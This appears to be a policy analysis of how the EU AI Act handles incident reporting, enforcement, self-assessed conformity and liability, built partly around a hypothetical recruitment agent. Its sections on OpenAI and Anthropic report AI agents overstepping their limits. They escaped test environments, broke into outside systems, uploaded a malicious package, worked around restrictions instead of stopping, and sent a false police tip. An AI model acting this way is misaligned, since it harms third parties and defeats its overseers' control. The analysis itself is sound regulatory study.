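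If the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applied, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office. Hugging Face had no such duty because the models weren't its own. Under the code, OpenAI had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. If it learned this only from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, a report on 21 July would have been on time. If it knew earlier, the deadline was earlier.

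Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, but the date is not public. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, however, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and Parliament didn't. Without the date and content of the report, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

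### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

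The legal questions are much the same as for OpenAI. Unauthorised access could be a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which Anthropic has also signed, even if it led to none of the harms in Article 3(49). The malicious package is the stronger case, because other users of the repository could have installed it. Whether Article 55 applied again depends on which models were already on the EU market. Commission officials said in July that Anthropic had briefed them, but it is not public whether it then filed a formal report.

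On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

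In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times.

The delay probably broke no deadline in the Act, because the tip caused no known injury, damage or disruption, and an American police force's handling of a tip would rarely involve EU obligations on fundamental rights. The exclusion for testing offers Anthropic less protection here, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. But Article 55 would apply only if the model counts as having systemic risk, and outsiders can't confirm that for one of Anthropic's smaller models.

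The incident could have been reportable if the model had instead sent the tip to police in Lille, France, and named a real person as the murderer. Anthropic might then have breached the GDPR by processing false personal data, even if the police ignored the tip. The code would have given Anthropic 15 days to report the incident, starting when it became aware of it rather than weeks earlier, when the model sent the tip.

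Under Recital 97, the model duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. An unreleased model that sorts the company's meeting notes would be exempt, but arguably not one that writes the code for its commercial products or one that sends accusations to the police.

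### What the AI Office has done

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office has already used its new power to demand information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

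The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. She did not name the companies. Five days earlier, the Commission had convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's web page for the panel.

The public record on individual reports is thin:

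| Event | Harm known publicly | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Breach of systems, no customer data stolen | Yes, date not public |
| OpenAI's agents on the German-language wiki | None measured | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software registry | Disputed | None by 18 September |
| Claude models in companies' systems | Unauthorised access, malicious package | Not public; companies' first disclosures preceded by a briefing |
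| Claude's false police tip | None known | Not public |

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed such a filing, and Hennis based an analysis on this. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident, not the wiki one. Euractiv's account is somewhat more credible because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but the Commission has published no report that would settle the matter.

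Independent security researchers brought the RubyGems case to light, saying that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks. The AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. The Office has not said publicly whether it considers any of these events a serious incident, or whether it thinks a report was missing or late.

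OpenAI's reporting practice has become somewhat more visible. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public information on the company's framework for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

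### Warnings that cause no harm

The European Commission lists early detection of risks as the first aim of Article 73, but an event counts as a serious incident only once it has caused harm. Critics of this threshold can cite OpenAI's own account, in which the company saw escapes about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure and later acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. A duty to report those escapes would have given the AI Office time to ask why the evaluation was still running.

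Other fields and laws show that reporting doesn't have to wait for harm. Küsters compares AI testing with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that "could have caused harm" as incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*), so its coverage doesn't depend on a release as Article 55's does. Its reportable events include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured, but exclude such behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

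The objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could review. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 people, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the company with 10,000 alerts a month forwarded all of them, and an official spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take almost 1,700 hours a month, or the working time of about twelve people. Three such companies would occupy the whole unit, mostly with false alarms. Companies might prefer to report everything, because an important warning would then be harder to find.

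This is a good argument against forwarding raw alerts, but a much weaker one against reporting confirmed escapes. So few escapes became public in 2026 that 36 people could read about them all. The code also already has a category for near misses, which the Act lacks. Hennis finds it in three measures, under which signatories use near misses to identify risks and may have to reassess their safety framework or update a model report in response. Signatories therefore already have to track near misses, and notifying the AI Office of those in which an agent left its permitted environment would add little work. The notice could be shorter than a serious incident report, and the office could ask for more information if it saw a pattern.

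A wider reporting duty would still depend on companies noticing incidents. Outsiders found the wiki posts and the activity on RubyGems, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. The code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report one long after it happened and still meet the deadline. A company that had to report every near miss would also have one more reason not to look for them. To avoid rewarding poor monitoring, the AI Office would have to check how companies monitor their test runs as well as what they report.

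## Enforcement, conformity checks and compensation

The AI Office needs a company's records to find out how the company monitors its test runs, and it has been able to demand them since 2 August 2026. Both the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities can establish a breach, which may lead to a fine, but fines go to public funds. An applicant who wants compensation has to go to a civil court, which may have to decide for itself whether anyone broke the law.

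### What the AI Office can demand

Formally, the powers over model makers belong to the European Commission, and the AI Office exercises them.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, if the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the model maker to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
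| 101 | Impose a fine |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a model maker with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information the Commission wants and the deadline. An incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine under Article 101, even if the model otherwise complies.

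The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the Commission's detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including access that the company doesn't give its own staff. It can also have the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, presumably so the company can't learn the test questions.

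When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the experts' independence, but it may rule out people who know the most advanced models best, since many of them have worked with the providers.

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can fine the company. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, for instance to keep a model off the market. It needs only prima facie evidence of a breach to order them.

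These rules cover models. The equivalent rules for AI systems supervised by the AI Office were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing fines, with a maximum of ten years.

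### Requests for information, but no fines so far

The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the code of practice or to be complying in another way.

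The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins followed in October. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc adds that proceedings could open in December or January. No fine under the model rules has become public.

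Bloomberg's sources also suggested that a case could be based on the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would avoid the dispute over whether anyone had to report the incidents, but it could fail because the Act exempts research. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the assessment of a model already on sale had missed the same dangerous abilities.

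Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, about four months after the largest platforms came under the rules, and the first fine took another two years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has nevertheless faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI enforcement.

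In November, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use its full powers, including evaluations and fines. They also want it to be able to verify what companies report about computing power and test results. The second demand is probably more important, because a request for information produces only the company's own account. An evaluation can show whether that account is true, but the unit responsible has 36 people, roughly one for each provider that received a request in August.

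### Where to complain

| Who can complain | Where | About what |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including applicant 217 | National market surveillance authority | Systems such as the recruitment agent |
| Anyone | AI Office's complaint tool | Systems that only the AI Office supervises |
| The software firm, as a downstream provider | AI Office's channel for downstream providers | A model maker's breach of Articles 53 to 55 |
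| People who work for or with a provider or deployer | AI Office's whistleblower tool | Breaches that could endanger rights, health or public trust |

Only the whistleblower tool is anonymous. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the software firm to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the model maker may easily guess who complained if only a few customers have asked it for the missing test results. The firm also depends on the model maker for its product.

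If applicant 217 complains to a national authority under Article 85, the authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't give the applicant a right to a decision or require the authority to report back. A data protection authority must tell a complainant about the progress and outcome of the case, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't. An applicant with grounds for both complaints will probably learn more from the data protection authority.

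### National authorities

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Article 74 allows access to a high-risk system's source code only when the authority needs it to assess conformity and has exhausted other ways of checking.

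Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. By March 2026, eight had notified the Commission of a single contact point, according to a European Parliament think tank briefing cited by Yicai. The Commission's April list also had eight countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain), but three of their choices were not yet final. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* shows that Germany has since set up a contact point, so the number is now at least nine.

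A state can have a contact point without having settled who enforces the Act. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute considered the position on enforcement authorities clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. In Denmark, the transparency rules started without a national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A person there who encountered an undisclosed chatbot that week had a right to a notice but no Danish authority to complain to.

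The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the same maximum will apply to most of the high-risk duties from December 2027. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the software firm has a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000 for leaving out the notice in its chat window. Member states decide how far public bodies can be fined, so a city council that uses the agent might face no fine.

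This maximum applies to breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not to breaches of the right to an explanation in Article 86. Member states can set their own penalties for breaches it does not cover. An employer that refuses to explain a rejection may therefore face no fine, or a smaller one than an employer that fails to keep its logs.

### Most providers check their own systems

From December 2027, the software firm must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a new recruitment agent. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this without an outside assessor:

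1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as testing, data management and who is responsible for what.
2. It compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the agent, and its plan for monitoring it, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the agent in an EU database.

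The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. These must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. If those standards are missing, biometric systems therefore need an outside assessment, while providers of recruitment systems assess their own work without an agreed measure.

The CE marking on a recruitment agent rests on the developer's own assessment, not on outside approval. If the developer has tested the agent only on one-page CVs, no outside body has to check for this before the sale. Self-assessment can be defended on practical grounds, since a notified body could hardly reassess every agent that changes each month. But it makes later checks by the authorities more important, and several member states were slow to appoint those authorities.

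A provider that declares its system not high-risk under Article 6(3) avoids the conformity assessment. The Commission proposed exempting these providers from registration too, but the legislators kept the requirement and only simplified the procedure, Cooley reports. Authorities will therefore have a list of providers that exempted themselves, which is a sensible place to start looking for recruitment tools that should fall under the full rules.

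### The state of the standards

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The drafts most relevant to transparency and accountability are:

| Subject | Draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency towards deployers, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment from 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
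| Technical groundwork for logs | ISO/IEC 24970 | Final-draft stage by June 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Not yet out for comment in early 2026 |
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | Out for comment from October 2025 |

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a reference to any of these in the Official Journal, so none of them gives a presumption of conformity. Companies often advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. Such a certificate may help a firm organise its work, but it gives no presumption of conformity either.

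If prEN 18229-1 is published in May 2027, the Commission will still have to assess the standard and publish its reference. If that takes three months, the software firm will have about three months left before the high-risk rules start. In the meantime, it can build most of its logging from the draft, though it may have to change some of it later.

### The dispute over the postponement

Supporters of the postponement argue that it's unfair to make a company sign a declaration of conformity, under threat of a fine, when nobody has settled what conformity involves. Large companies could pay lawyers and engineers to make a defensible guess, while smaller ones might leave the market or write documentation that the standard would soon make useless. According to Cooley, the 16 extra months also give businesses time to build compliance programmes. Many authorities weren't ready for August 2026 either.

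Critics, including civil-society groups and trade unions, reply that employers keep using these systems during the delay. If a large employer fills 50 vacancies in those 16 months and receives 400 applications for each, its agent will score 20,000 applications, and the Act will not require the employer to tell applicants about the scoring. The delay also allows more agents to benefit from the grace period for older systems.

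The critics can also point out that standards are voluntary and that the GDPR has required "appropriate" security since 2018 without a harmonised standard to define it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the GDPR doesn't make companies certify a product before they sell it. But it shows that companies can follow a general duty before detailed specifications exist.

The lack of standards is a good reason to delay some duties and a poor reason to delay others. A firm that has to choose an accuracy measure, or decide how much an agent must log, benefits greatly from a standard. An employer doesn't need one to tell 400 applicants that an AI system will score them, or to keep logs that already exist. The legislators could have postponed the technical requirements and let the notices start in August 2026, so that applicants would at least have known about the scoring and been able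 to ask about it.

The Commission's original proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which give companies and applicants certainty. But if the standards are late again, the case for postponement will be just as strong in 2027 as it was in 2026.

### Two directives on liability

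In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation under national fault-based law. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. When it announced the proposal, the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case the directive would help with. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

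The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, but substantially modifying an older agent after the 2026 date can bring it under the new rules.

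A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

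The European Commission's *AI Act* acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, "such as in a hiring decision". Its rules address this problem but don't provide compensation for the person affected.

### Applicant 217 goes to court

Suppose applicant 217 sues the software firm over an agent that came onto the market in January 2027. The agent is a product, and the firm is its manufacturer. Reading only one page of a two-page CV looks like a defect. The court can order the firm to hand over the logs, which show the faulty request to the PDF reader. If the firm has deleted them, the court may presume that the agent was defective.

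The claim would still fail, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. Its recitals state that purely economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. If a defective warehouse robot breaks someone's arm, that person can claim lost wages because they result from the injury. Applicant 217 lost a possible salary but was not injured. An applicant who became clinically depressed after the rejection might have a claim, but would have to prove that the agent's error caused the illness.

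Discrimination law is more promising, because applicant 217 can sue the employer for indirect age discrimination if the skipped pages put older applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose the agent skipped a page for 24 of the 80 applicants over 50 (30%) but for 16 of the 320 younger ones (5%). Figures like these would probably shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would then have to justify the difference or show that it did not discriminate.

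The figures are hard to get. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a case from Germany, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that rejected job applicants have no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But a court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules don't apply to this claim, so applicant 217 would depend on national procedure, a data protection request or help from an equality body.

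Compensation may be small even if the applicant wins. If the missing page kept applicant 217 off a shortlist of 20 equally promising people, the chance of getting the job was about 5%. Assuming the job would have paid €8,000 a year more for two years, the expected loss is €800. Courts can also award money for the discrimination itself, but German law caps this at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job even without the discrimination.

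The third option is a claim for damages under the GDPR. The agent recorded three years of experience instead of eight, so the employer made its decision on inaccurate personal data. The applicant can claim for financial or non-material harm, however minor, but must prove that the breach caused actual harm. The employer can avoid liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult after a four-second review.

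The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped applicant 217 get the logs for the discrimination claim, but it would not have created a new kind of compensable loss. If the agent had skipped pages equally often for every age group, the applicant would probably have had only the GDPR claim, because national laws rarely make a private employer compensate a good candidate it overlooked by mistake.
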